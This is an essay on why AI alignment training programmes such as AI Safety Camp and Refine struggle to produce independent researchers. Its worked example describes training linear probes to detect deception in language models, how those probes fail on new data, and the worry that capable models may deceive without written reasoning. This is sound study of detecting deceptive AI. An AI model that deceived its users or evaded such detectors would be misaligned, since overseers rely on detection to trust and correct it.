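# Why AI alignment training programmes struggle to produce independent researchers

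## What research judgement is and how newcomers are trained

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, do what their developers and users intend. Newcomers often enter the field through reading courses, coding bootcamps, team projects and mentored fellowships run outside universities. These programmes last from a week to a few months and take people with a background in programming, mathematics or science.

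Organisers and critics of the programmes both complain that participants learn the techniques, but few leave able to choose a good problem and judge their own ideas. This may be an overstatement, since some alumni have founded research organisations. Some people in the field also doubt that it needs many researchers of that kind. Assessing the complaint requires first defining the ability that participants are said to lack.

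Research judgement is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, pick the next step and tell when an idea or result is wrong. The field usually calls it "research taste", though some definitions of taste cover only the choice of direction. *Research Taste*, a short entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, defines taste as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a career guide, similarly defines it as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. L Rudolf L's *A model of research skill* (2024) also includes the knack of picking likely hypotheses and informative experiments from a very large number of options, but treats suspicion of one's own results as a separate skill. Methods training, by contrast, teaches techniques with known right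 answers, such as training a model or running a standard tool for looking inside one.

### A worked example: a probe for deception

Suppose a newcomer wants to detect when a language model is deceiving its user. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Call that list *h*. A linear probe computes

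p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until *p* comes out high on deceptive examples and low on honest ones.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in full how to train a probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They take about 200 simple factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert each one as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activity at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, average it over the response, and fit the probe to predict which instruction came before. They drop the last five tokens of each response so that the probe cannot succeed merely by detecting whether the statement turned out true.

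A competent programmer can learn all of this in a few days. The code runs or it crashes, and a teacher can check the output against a known answer. But the recipe leaves four decisions open, and teachers have no known answers for those.

Whether the question matters depends on which kind of deception the newcomer has in mind. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes a stick insect's camouflage, which fools predators without any attempt to do so. They also set aside flattery by chatbots. In their view, flattery can harm people, but developers can measure it from the model's behaviour and probably train it away, so the case for a detector that reads the model's internals is much weaker, however accurate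 the detector is.

Then the newcomer has to decide what would count as failure. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on separate parts of the same deception dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The standard probe, trained only on the simple facts, averaged 0.689 across the ten. On one dataset, where a model under pressure contradicts facts it knows, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. So a newcomer who defines success as a high score on held-out data of the same kind has chosen a test that the probe is very unlikely to fail.

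Researchers also need to check the labels. One item in MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. A reassuring reply counts as dishonest under the benchmark's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the President, but its reply included stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model saw the scene as more than a writing exercise. A probe that flags this reply may be detecting play-acting rather than dishonesty.

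Choosing a control (a comparison that rules out a less interesting explanation) takes more thought than running one. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies a different subject but also uses probes, describes two that would work here. In one, the researchers shuffle the training labels and refit the probe; if it still scores well, something is wrong with the procedure. In the other, they fit the same classifier to short letter sequences from the text instead of the model's internal activity, which shows how well it can score from the wording alone. Both controls are sensible, and a newcomer could run both in an afternoon.

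A deception probe could pass the shuffled-label control and still be useless. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a less obvious check, in which probes read the model's activity over inserted responses that gave no answer, so no response was more of a lie than any other. The probes still distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones. They had detected the instruction, so a high score on that task does not by itself show that a probe can detect lying. Researchers had to suspect this problem before they could design a test for it.

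The last judgement is when to stop. Natarajan and colleagues tried dozens of differently worded instruction pairs. Choosing a single wording with the help of a small held-back sample raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset after seeing the scores raised it to 0.797, a figure they call a ceiling. A newcomer who kept rewording until the number looked good would report something like the higher figure in good faith. Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) explains that this is hard to catch because too little scepticism just feels like doing research.

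### Four levels of independence

A person may be able to make some of these decisions but not others, so independence comes in degrees. The four levels in the table are a provisional way to compare programmes and do not come from the field's literature.

| Level of independence | What the researcher decides | In the deception project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carrying out a given experiment | How to make it run correctly | Trains the probe on instruction pairs that someone else supplied, and reports the AUC |
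| 2. Choosing the next experiment | Which test would reveal most about the result so far | Tries the probe on responses that contain no lie |
| 3. Choosing the question | Whether the project deserves the time, and what might deserve it more | Puts the probe aside and asks which examples of deception anyone could label with confidence |
| 4. Setting an agenda that others can work on | Which questions belong together, and why answers to them would help | Lays out a connected set of questions about detecting deception, with an argument that the answers would reduce the risk from AI |

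*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* contains the closest earlier version of these levels, sorting jobs into two kinds. Employers expect research contributors to carry out projects quickly and research leads to choose good projects and lead them. The guide acknowledges that the two kinds overlap, because a contributor still has to decide how to move a project forward. That decision is level two, which is easy to overlook when there are only two categories. The guide calls level four a high bar and names Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as people who have met it.

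The paper by Smith and colleagues, which offers no better probe, is a fair example of level three. In it, they argue that the shortage of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to deception research, and that people should work on fixing it.

All three of its authors work at Google DeepMind, so they are not "independent" in the sense common in the field, where the word often describes a person's employment. ARENA, a coding bootcamp in London, uses it this way when it lists the "independent and externally affiliated" researchers who share its building, and the career guide offers "independent" as an alternative to industry, nonprofit and academic posts. Below, an independent researcher is someone who can choose and direct their own research, whoever pays them, and a person who works outside any institution is a self-employed researcher. A salaried scientist who sets the agenda for a whole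 team is therefore independent, but a self-employed researcher may not be, since they may spend a year's grant carrying out somebody else's idea.

### Why judgement is slow to learn

In a typical coding exercise, the learner writes a function, runs the tests that come with it, and knows within seconds whether it works. A learner can be corrected twenty times in an afternoon. After choosing a research question, however, a researcher may wait months for a result, and if it is disappointing, it is hard to tell whether the cause was a poor idea, poor execution, or bad luck.

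L Rudolf L uses a four-step proof to show how small differences in judgement compound into large differences in output. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time completes the proof in about 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), compared with about 13% for someone who picks it 60% of the time.

The same numbers also show how little a single project teaches. The better researcher still fails 59% of the time and the weaker one 87%, so one failure multiplies the odds that a person has the better judgement by only 0.59/0.87, or about 0.68. It would take six failures in a row for the evidence to reach ten to one. At several months a project, that is years of work to learn something a coding test would reveal by lunchtime. (Real research does not come in four equal and unrelated steps, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.)

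The obvious shortcut is to rely on someone else's judgement. L Rudolf L estimates that a large machine learning experiment might take a month to set up and run, while an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which is roughly 7,000 times faster per idea. That figure counts every hour of the month, including nights, and compares a mentor's forecast with an actual result, which L Rudolf L acknowledges is worth more. Even if the forecast is worth much less, asking a mentor still has a big advantage.

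The shortcut is less reliable in alignment than in a settled science because experts disagree about what counts as progress. The 2022 career guide reports widespread disagreement over the relative value of different kinds of work. The problem is worst in conceptual research, which asks what the alignment problem is and which approaches could solve it, mostly through argument and mathematics. The guide says this work requires especially strong taste because there is so little feedback from reality. In empirical research, which tests claims by experiments on AI models, results can at least show that a researcher is wrong. But even there competent people can disagree, as they did in the MASK example over whether a benchmark item contains any deception in the relevant sense. A newcomer who takes an idea to two mentors may get incompatible judgements and have no way to tell which mentor to learn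 from.

Alignment research faces a further obstacle that most sciences do not, because the systems of most concern may not exist yet. Smith and colleagues accept that current models show early signs of scheming, but they worry that nobody has enough examples of strategic deception that they could label with confidence, and that the clearest cases so far come from models that state their intentions in written reasoning. More capable models may deceive without writing anything down. A detector that works on today's models might not work on those, and until someone has examples to test it on, the newcomer who built it cannot find out whether the project was a good idea, even if the detector scores well in the meantime.

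### The programmes a newcomer meets

Newcomers usually start with a reading course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free, runs online and takes 30 hours, either in six days or over six weeks. Each unit consists of two to three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour discussion with about eight peers and an expert facilitator. BlueDot offers researchers an overview of the open problems, so that they can see where their skills would be most useful, and offers engineers a way into the field from industry. It also aims to make participants strong candidates for fellowships. Those who want practical experience can apply for a follow-up, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, which involves 25 hours of project work with a weekly group check-in.

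ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a coding bootcamp, is more intensive. Its ninth round runs in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week of revision, and expects about 30 participants. Its stated mission is to give talented people the machine learning engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute directly to technical AI safety. Participants spend most of the early days on structured exercises in pairs, and the first main week includes linear probes. In the probe exercises they replicate two well-known papers, one of them on how models represent true and false statements. These exercises teach only methods, since other people chose the questions years ago and the answers are already published. In the final week, participants do a project with guidance. ARENA recommends replicating a paper but will also support other well-scoped ideas.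 Because the bootcamp aims to teach engineering skills, it would be odd to fault it for not producing people who set research agendas.

In a team project, newcomers work together on a piece of original research. LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme, full-time and in person in London, with a stipend of £11,000. The current round ends on 16 October 2026. LASR Labs recommends the programme to, among others, people who hope to publish in academia. The programme produced the probe study by Natarajan and colleagues, which has three equal first authors at LASR Labs and two co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. AI Safety Camp is another such programme, and its eleventh edition also produced a deception-probe paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). The worked example above is therefore close to what newcomers do on these projects.

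A mentored fellowship pairs each participant, or fellow, with an established researcher. MATS and Pivotal both work this way. Pivotal says it aims to get more talented people working seriously on making AI go well. Its latest round ran for nine weeks in London, from 29 June to 28 August 2026. Each Pivotal fellow works on a research project, meets one-to-one with an outside mentor every week, and gets weekly help from a research manager with scoping the project, getting unstuck and planning a career. Strong projects can receive up to six more months of funding and mentoring.

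A doctorate takes years, and all of these programmes are much shorter, even with an extension. In nine weeks, a fellow can have about nine conversations with a mentor and run two large experiments, if each takes a month. The fellow has time to choose only one project, and it may not be clear whether the choice was good until long after the programme ends.

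## Short team projects: AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that each work on one project, part-time and online, for about three months. It has run since 2018, long enough for evaluators to trace what participants did next and for critics to disagree about whether it was worth the money.

In *AI Safety Research Camp*, their original proposal, the founders planned for about 20 people in teams of three to five. They hoped to attract people who were unsure whether research suited them and did not want to start a doctorate to find out, though they did not expect the camp to fully replace one. In spring 2018, Linsefors, who initiated the camp, and her co-organisers brought five teams to Gran Canaria for ten days to start work that could lead to published papers. For the second camp, in Prague that October, AI Safety Camp added seven weeks of online preparation before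 the ten days and asked for a paper, a long blog post or a code repository at the end.

### Who chooses the question

The organisers have changed their minds several times about who should choose the research question. Remmelt Ellen, who ran the programme with Linda Linsefors for years, says that at the first camp, participants who already knew the field proposed topics and formed teams around them. Later editions admitted people who had thought less about what to work on. At the fifth, in 2021, six teams had four months to agree on their own proposals and carry them out. Few teams in those years had a suitable mentor. The organisers mostly gave them a list of willing mentors to contact once they had picked a topic, so any advice that the topic was poor came late.

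By 2022, mentors chose the problems and participants applied to work on them. Since 2023, "research leads", now called project leads, have proposed the projects, recruited teams and worked alongside them. A lead may be only a year into a doctorate. Linsefors has defended this arrangement mainly by arguing that it scales, since well-known mentors are scarce and planning and leading one project is much easier than mentoring people in general.

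AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. The previous autumn, the camp invited project proposals from people with some research experience. They could borrow somebody else's idea, but they had to understand it and know why they wanted to work on it. Everyone who applied by 28 September got at least one call with the camp's staff and could revise their plan until 19 October. The organisers judged only the revised version. They then published the accepted projects and took applications from prospective team members until 23 November. The project leads picked their own teams.

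AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page listed 27 public projects. The camp asked team members for ten hours a week plus weekly meetings, up from five hours a week in the ninth edition two years earlier. Over 13 weeks, ten hours a week is 130 hours, or just over three weeks of full-time work.

The teams set out to produce very different things. One planned a YouTube channel about the risk of losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers. Another planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs and deliver code, a short paper and a checklist for regulators. A third wanted to find the smallest set of assumptions from which human extinction follows, and expected to end with a LessWrong post. A fourth planned to study why probes fail on new data, the problem in the worked example above.

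Project leads now get most of the practice in choosing a question. Team members pick a project from a list of short summaries, then help to carry it out and perhaps to decide what to try next. In the terms of the earlier table, most members practise levels one and two, while the lead also practises level three. Staff give the lead their criticism of the question in October, about three months before the team starts work. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* describes this individual feedback on proposals as the organisers' biggest bottleneck, in a year when two staff served 159 participants.

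In practice the division is looser. Ellen reported in 2022 that at least half of the teams explored angles their mentors had not planned, and one lead in the 2026 edition intended to negotiate the actual plan with the team. A confident team member can get some practice at choosing a direction, but the format does not guarantee it.

### What participants got out of it

Charlie Steiner, a self-employed alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022. Before the interviews, he thought of the camp as 35% signalling (giving people something to show employers and funders), 25% direct research and 15% learning. Afterwards he put it at 35% testing fit, 30% signalling and 15% direct research, with the rest divided among various other things and no separate share for learning. Ellen replied that these weights matched his impressions of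 the first five camps, although he found networking hard to separate from the other categories. He guessed that direct research and testing fit would swap places in the in-person editions he was then planning. All of these percentages are the two men's impressions rather than measurements.

Participants told Steiner that the camp was fairly short, that they could have been more ambitious, and that they wanted to produce something they were proud of. They often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Some discovered that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner reasonably counted as a success, since it is far better to find this out in a hundred hours than in the second year of a doctorate.

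Steiner was surprised by how little the mentors mattered. Most understandably did not put in a lot of time, so their teams made the project decisions themselves, with occasional advice from the mentor, who also proofread the final report. These teams had plenty of freedom to exercise judgement but received little correction. Steiner suspected that the organisers had moved to mentor-chosen topics because some teams had picked bad projects and run into trouble. He was unsure whether better topics would make up for any loss of engagement.

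Steiner also argued that the camp's fixed length affects which projects people attempt. A short programme needs easy projects, which every subfield has, but a fixed deadline also favours projects that take a predictable amount of time. Suppose an engineering-like project always takes 100 hours, while an exploratory one takes either 40 or 160 with equal odds, which also averages 100. With 120 hours available, the team on the engineering-like project always finishes and the team on the exploratory one fails half the time, however good its people are. A team that wants something to present in April will choose the engineering-like project. Conceptual research involves a lot of what Steiner called "inherent flailing around", so the deadline discourages it most.

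Steiner doubted that closer supervision would help, since it may be just as hard to predict how long a mentor's ideas will take as a participant's. He added that the mentor and the participants might produce more in total by working on different things. Ellen thought the first point more likely right than wrong. On the second, he was sure that mentoring did not raise total output over the five months of the camp, but very unsure about the following decades. He leaned slightly towards mentoring being worthwhile overall, though teams working from a mentor's established approach would be less likely to come up with a new one.

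Ellen also said that future editions might specialise in less explored areas, which would need more time or more intensive work. The online camp has since shortened from roughly five months in 2022 to three. Weekly hours have increased since 2024, but the deadline is still fixed, so Steiner's argument still applies.

The two men differed more on whether anyone should tell participants how well they had done. Steiner opposed public grades, which he thought would create bad incentives and hurt feelings, but he considered honest private feedback one of the camp's key jobs. Ellen replied that the organisers had discussed evaluating participants early on, so that they could recommend the best to senior researchers, but decided against it because they feared people would feel watched and start to compete. He also doubted that organisers could judge work on such a variety of open problems. That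 is a fair worry, but without evaluation, a participant who has made a poor choice has no reliable way to find out. Ellen also wrote that the camp had never set out to educate people, who in his view teach themselves.

### Arb Research's count of new researchers

In January 2024, the research consultancy Arb Research published an impact assessment that the camp's organisers had commissioned. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote it, surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about a tenth of everyone who had taken part. People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer such a survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online.

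| What Arb counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked participants whose first publication on AI or AI safety came after camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Tracked participants who plausibly changed career towards AI safety after camp | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called camp pivotal in starting alignment work | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Survey respondents who called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking | 8 of 24 | 33.3% |
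| The same 4 pivotal cases, if camp converted nobody who ignored the survey | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The first row leaves out the camp project itself and any follow-on work from it. To get from 21 people to eight, Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. (Arb gives the number of pivotal survey replies as four in one place and five in another.)

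Arb took 7.9% as the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that between 5% and 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. This range is rather narrow for the data. With eight people out of 101, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, before allowing for doubt about whether the evaluators read those eight careers correctly. Arb's method also has no comparison group, and even an imperfect one would have helped. About 220 people a year applied to join teams between 2022 and 2024, and the later careers of those who did not get in would give some idea of what motivated newcomers do without the camp, although the camp presumably accepts stronger candidates.

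The cost estimate divides a year's spending by the number of people converted:

cost per new researcher = yearly spending / (participants × conversion rate)

Arb assumed 100 participants a year, spending of $60,000 to $300,000 and a conversion rate of 5% to 10%. Those assumptions allow a cost per conversion from $6,000 ($60,000 for 10 conversions) to $60,000 ($300,000 for 5). The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from pairing the small budget with the low rate, which gives $12,000, and the large budget with the high rate, which gives $30,000.

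The budget accounts for most of the tenfold spread, since it varies by a factor of five and the conversion rate only by a factor of two. The organisers proposed these budgets for future camps, whereas the conversion rate comes from past ones. Stipends made up most of the difference between the cheap and expensive editions then planned, and Arb had no evidence on whether stipends help anyone become a researcher. At the survey's very pessimistic 1.6% rate, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

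The calculation leaves out participants' own time. Steiner estimated that a camp project takes about a hundred hours, so 100 participants would contribute 10,000 hours. At Arb's conversion rates, that is 1,000 to 2,000 hours for each new researcher, and 2,000 hours is roughly a year of full-time work. Many of the other participants still benefited by testing their fit or meeting collaborators. But the camp relies mostly on unpaid labour, which matters when a funder compares it with a paid year of training.

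Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the field. It calculated that the fund paid about $53,000 a year to people building their research skills and about $80,000 a year to fund a researcher. Arb argued that the camp would compare well even if every training grant had produced a new researcher. But it warned that programmes work at different stages of a career, and it had no comparable figures for MATS. It tentatively concluded that creating researchers this way does slightly more good than funding a typical project, but acknowledged that assessing the researchers' quality could change the answer.

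For the question of research judgement, Arb's starting assumptions matter more than its cost figures. It modelled a field's output as

number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

where allocation means how well researchers are matched to projects. Better judgement would show up mainly as productivity. Arb accepted that a camp could raise productivity by teaching good research habits, but thought that so short a programme probably could not change it in the long term. Because productivity is also very hard to measure, Arb left it out and counted people instead. It did not assess the quality of research done during the camp or afterwards.

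The first row of the table counts a person who publishes once after the camp as a new researcher, whether they chose the question or ran someone else's experiments. Arb described Fabien Roger, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as representative of the eight apparent career changes, and singled out Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as the most impactful. These examples show that camp alumni can get serious research jobs, but Arb's data cannot show whether the camp improved their judgement or simply introduced capable people to the field.

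Arb, which did the counting, had ties to the camp. It gave Gavin Leech, one of its co-founders, as a typical example of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and AI Safety Camp includes two Arb founders in its list of alumni positions. Ellen said that Leech had deliberately stepped back and put Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge, although Yagudin had attended early editions. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence it. Some readers were unconvinced, since evaluators rarely publish harsh findings about a client. The figure of 21 comes from publication records that anyone can check, but the figure of eight depends much more on interpretation, and a sympathetic evaluator could raise it without meaning to.

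### The dispute over money and output

By July 2022 the camp had received $600,000, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, nearly half of it from the Future Fund. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case creditors reclaimed it. They ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The day after Arb's assessment appeared, Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) said in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they would not run a tenth without new funding.

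In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. They noted that nearly all the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. Of the two later ones, one had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. An alumnus replied that the page listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. Linsefors said the list covered only direct output from camp projects, while most of the value lay in what participants learned and did later. Ellen pointed to about 50 outputs from past camps, including forum posts, and said the camp did not push teams towards selective journals.

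In the discussion's one direct attempt to judge quality, the same commenter compared a camp team's forum post with one of their own on a related subject. The commenter's post had taken nine person-weeks and, in their opinion, was not quite good enough to publish. The camp team's post seemed slightly weaker to them, and they estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and pointed out that the team were beginners who worked about ten hours a week and spent much of that time learning the subject. Another reader at first found the commenter's criticism helpful but later found the replies more helpful, and thought the lack of papers fairly unsurprising for a programme aimed at early-stage researchers.

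The commenter's objection to Arb's metric is harder to answer. If a few people produce most of the valuable research in a field, a count of new researchers is a poor measure of a programme's impact. Suppose eight people join the field after the camp, and one produces ten units of value while the others produce one each. If that person would have joined without the camp, the number of researchers it added falls only from eight to seven, but the value it added falls by 59%, from 17 units to seven.

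The camp's follow-on grants suggest that outcomes really are this uneven. In December 2024 the organisers listed about $1.4 million in grants to 11 projects that had started at the camp. Four received about 92% of the money, and one of these, on policy proposals for high-risk AI, received $594,000. Funders award grants based on what they expect from a project, so grants are a crude measure of its research value.

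Linsefors accepted that impact is concentrated. She said that having no very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. It does have some, she said, but she was not certain how successful they would have been without it. One donor to the 2024 fundraiser, a camp alumnus, thought there was a good chance that they themselves would never have entered the field without the camp. The donor worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that two alumni co-founded. Such testimony helps show whether the camp made a difference, though people are not always good at judging what they would otherwise have done.

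She also argued that a low bar for entry helps find exceptional people. Selective programmes miss some of them, and some camp participants have gone on to MATS. If nobody can tell in advance who will do outstanding work, it makes sense to give many people a chance and spend little on each. The argument is weaker to the extent that selective programmes are already good at identifying those people.

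An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund made a more specific criticism after examining the research leads and their projects for a later online edition, probably that of 2023. The evaluator was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but only a small fraction of these projects seemed exciting, and the leads seemed markedly weaker than in the past. The evaluator therefore did not want to rely on the camp's track record and recommended against funding. The same doubt applies to Arb's conversion rate, which comes from the sixth edition and earlier, before leads chose the questions.

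Linsefors deliberately sets a low bar for projects. She accepts a proposal if it has a reasonable plan, a theory of change that works under some consistent set of assumptions, and no large risk of doing harm. She thinks the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet, so organisers should let people follow their own ideas. She also argues that participants are adults who can judge a plan before they join. Ellen, who believes AGI cannot be made safe, selected separately among projects to slow or stop AI. For the ninth edition, he and Linsefors rejected a third of the proposals in his area and a fifth of those in hers, and they admitted that as volunteers they lacked the time to be as selective as they wanted. Newcomers with little research judgement may struggle to use the freedom Linsefors offers, because they need that judgement to choose a good project from the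 list.

One participant in the 2023 edition, a software developer moving into AI safety, reports spending 453 hours on a camp project over ten to twelve months, several times what the programme asks for. A NeurIPS workshop eventually accepted the team's paper, so the project would count as a success if measured by publications, but the participant considers it a mistake. The participant thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months did not improve the results. Two applications to a bounty scheme at the UK AI Security Institute did more for the participant's career, though they took only a few hours each, plus about three weeks of work on one of them.

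The participant now advises beginners to start with one- or two-month projects that senior researchers or the community have approved. The participant did learn something about when to stop, but it took most of a year and came from hindsight rather than from anyone at the camp. This is one person's account, and another team member might remember the project differently.

The organisers have since started to give more attention to judgement. In January 2026, during the eleventh edition, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* sought at least $20,000 for the next one, with a goal of $90,000. The fundraiser promised to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously when people apply, so that participants would "develop stronger research intuitions" as well as learning by doing. On its donation page, AI Safety Camp also asks for money to give organisers time to guide applicants in examining their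 core assumptions. Because this scrutiny happens at the application stage, it would probably apply mostly to project leads, who are greatly outnumbered by the people who join their teams.

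## Asking newcomers to invent a research agenda: Refine

Refine asked newcomers to invent a research agenda, whereas most newcomers at AI Safety Camp join a project that someone else has planned. Adam Shimi ran this incubator for conceptual researchers from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, a London AI safety company then in its first year. He wanted agendas radically different from the existing ones, and by his own count, none of the five participants produced one. This is a harder test than level four of independence, since an agenda can be useful to others without being radically new.

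### Why Shimi wanted new agendas

Shimi explained his reasoning shortly before the programme began, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He did not think any existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution, but he expected many of them to be "productive mistakes" that later researchers could build on. He also argued from the history of science that important discoveries in confusing fields often come from evidence that many different approaches turn up, rather than from one genius who sees past the details. He concluded that alignment needed more people working from more angles, and he focused on conceptual researchers because most of the variety comes from them.

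He thought mentoring was partly to blame for the shortage. Most programmes trained newcomers under established conceptual researchers, so they also absorbed their mentor's picture of the problem, which made it hard to explore a very different approach. This was his objection to MATS, where fellows worked on their mentors' existing agendas. But newcomers who started alone got almost no feedback, because feedback comes mainly from other researchers and they usually did not know any.

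Shimi also rejected several supposed entry requirements. He thought that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that newcomers could pick up the relevant machine learning as they worked. He thought they did not need to read all the earlier work on alignment, because a few key ideas mattered more.

Shimi proposed a "generalist mentor" who could give feedback without passing on a particular agenda. Such a mentor understands the alignment problem well and can see the value and the flaws in almost any approach. Shimi took this role himself for all five participants, so none had an assigned mentor who specialised in their topic. This also saved the time of established researchers, who were scarce.

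### Two weeks of teaching and ten of feedback

Before the programme began, participants read five posts with different views of alignment, by Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. The plan was for them to spend one week on the history and philosophy of science, another on the epistemology of alignment (how researchers can come to know anything about the problem), and the remaining ten on their own ideas.

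During those weeks, each participant developed an idea, then discussed with Shimi its assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed. The idea was closed if it was irrelevant, if it could wait, or if nobody saw a clear way to improve or extend it. The participant then wrote it up and started another. If the idea was still open, the participant followed the directions suggested by the criticism and discussed it with Shimi again.

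Suppose a participant had proposed the deception probe from the worked example. Discussion might have revealed its assumption that somebody can label deceptive examples with confidence. The idea would stay open, but the next round would be about labels instead of probes. Participants get this level-three practice much faster than in a team project, because they can propose and drop several questions in the time a camp team spends on one. The drawback is that the correction comes from a mentor's opinion rather than a result.

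Shimi's *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* says that midway through the programme he was mostly pushing participants to generate and revise ideas. He focused less on making those ideas clear to other people, which he planned to concentrate on in October. This left about a month for turning the ideas into agendas others could use.

Like Ellen at AI Safety Camp, Shimi worried about making participants feel judged. He thought constant evaluation was corrosive, especially for people whose work may produce no results for years, so he decided to evaluate them only at selection and in the retrospective. During the programme he would criticise their ideas but concentrate on helping them do their best.

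The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the cohort, which began in France and was due to move to Conjecture's offices in London. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing, and worked full-time for twelve weeks. That gave each about 480 hours, nearly four times what AI Safety Camp now asks of a team member.

The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Paul Bricman and Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp. Shimi described two as deeply involved with the field, two as having thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one as relatively new to it, so Refine was not purely a test of what beginners can do.

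### Five recommendations and no new agendas

Shimi published his Conjecture retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine*, on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended. He did not say which participant was which.

| What participants were doing after Refine | Number |
|---|---|
| Pursuing their own research bets, which were not radically different from established approaches | 2 |
| Still building a research bet | 1 |
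| Had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (work that helps the field grow) | 1 |
| Felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment | 1 |

A research bet is an idea that looks promising enough to try for a few months. The two participants with their own bets had chosen a question, so they had reached at least level three. But Shimi had asked for radically different agendas, and he scored the programme 0 out of 5.

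The participants were much happier with Refine. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi reported that all five had become more productive, some at writing and others at revising ideas, and that they had met many alignment researchers. He expected most or all to make relevant contributions to the field.

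They had also published around 25 posts, about five each, on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong. Shimi found some of them exciting. The forum's *Refine* page lists Bricman's *Representational Tethers*, on tying a model's internal representations to human ones, and Chin's *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*. Chin's title is arguably a good sign, since research judgement includes noticing one's own mistakes, but a count of posts doesn't measure that.

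Five participants could reasonably recommend Refine despite its score of zero, because three months of paid time, useful contacts and steady feedback are valuable even without a new agenda. Participants can judge fairly reliably whether they write faster, but less reliably whether their ideas are good, because that judgement is part of what Refine was trying to teach. The survey was also unlikely to attract harsh answers, since only five people took it, Shimi knew them all, and the programme had promised to help them find funding or jobs.

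Outside opinion should have been a better guide, because Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Hubinger and Wentworth had all agreed to review at least a few participants' work and say whether it excited them. The retrospective does not give their individual verdicts. It mentions several alignment researchers who thought the participants had a deep model of the problem. A footnote in the forum version of *What I Learned Running Refine* adds that other feedback was negative, and that some participants had already been working in alignment. Shimi argued that praise counts for a lot in such a negative field. He may be right, but he did not report how many researchers gave praise and how many gave criticism. Having a deep model of the problem also does not guarantee having a promising way to attack it.

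### Whether zero out of five is a fair score

Shimi had described a more modest aim when he first advertised Refine. He hoped each participant would finish with a research bet that deserved funding and that they could investigate for another six months. Two of the five had probably met that standard, and a third was on the way. In a later forum discussion, someone who had talked to Shimi about Refine considered it more of a success than he did. They thought that his criterion was a bit harsh, because even a programme that did everything right should expect very few genuinely new directions, and that three months was clearly too short.

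If an incubator gave each participant a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 45%, all five would fail about one time in twenty. Refine's failure to produce such an agenda from five participants therefore makes it unlikely that its method works for most people, but is compatible with almost any lower success rate. A rate of 10% might even be excellent, given how few people have ever set an influential agenda in alignment.

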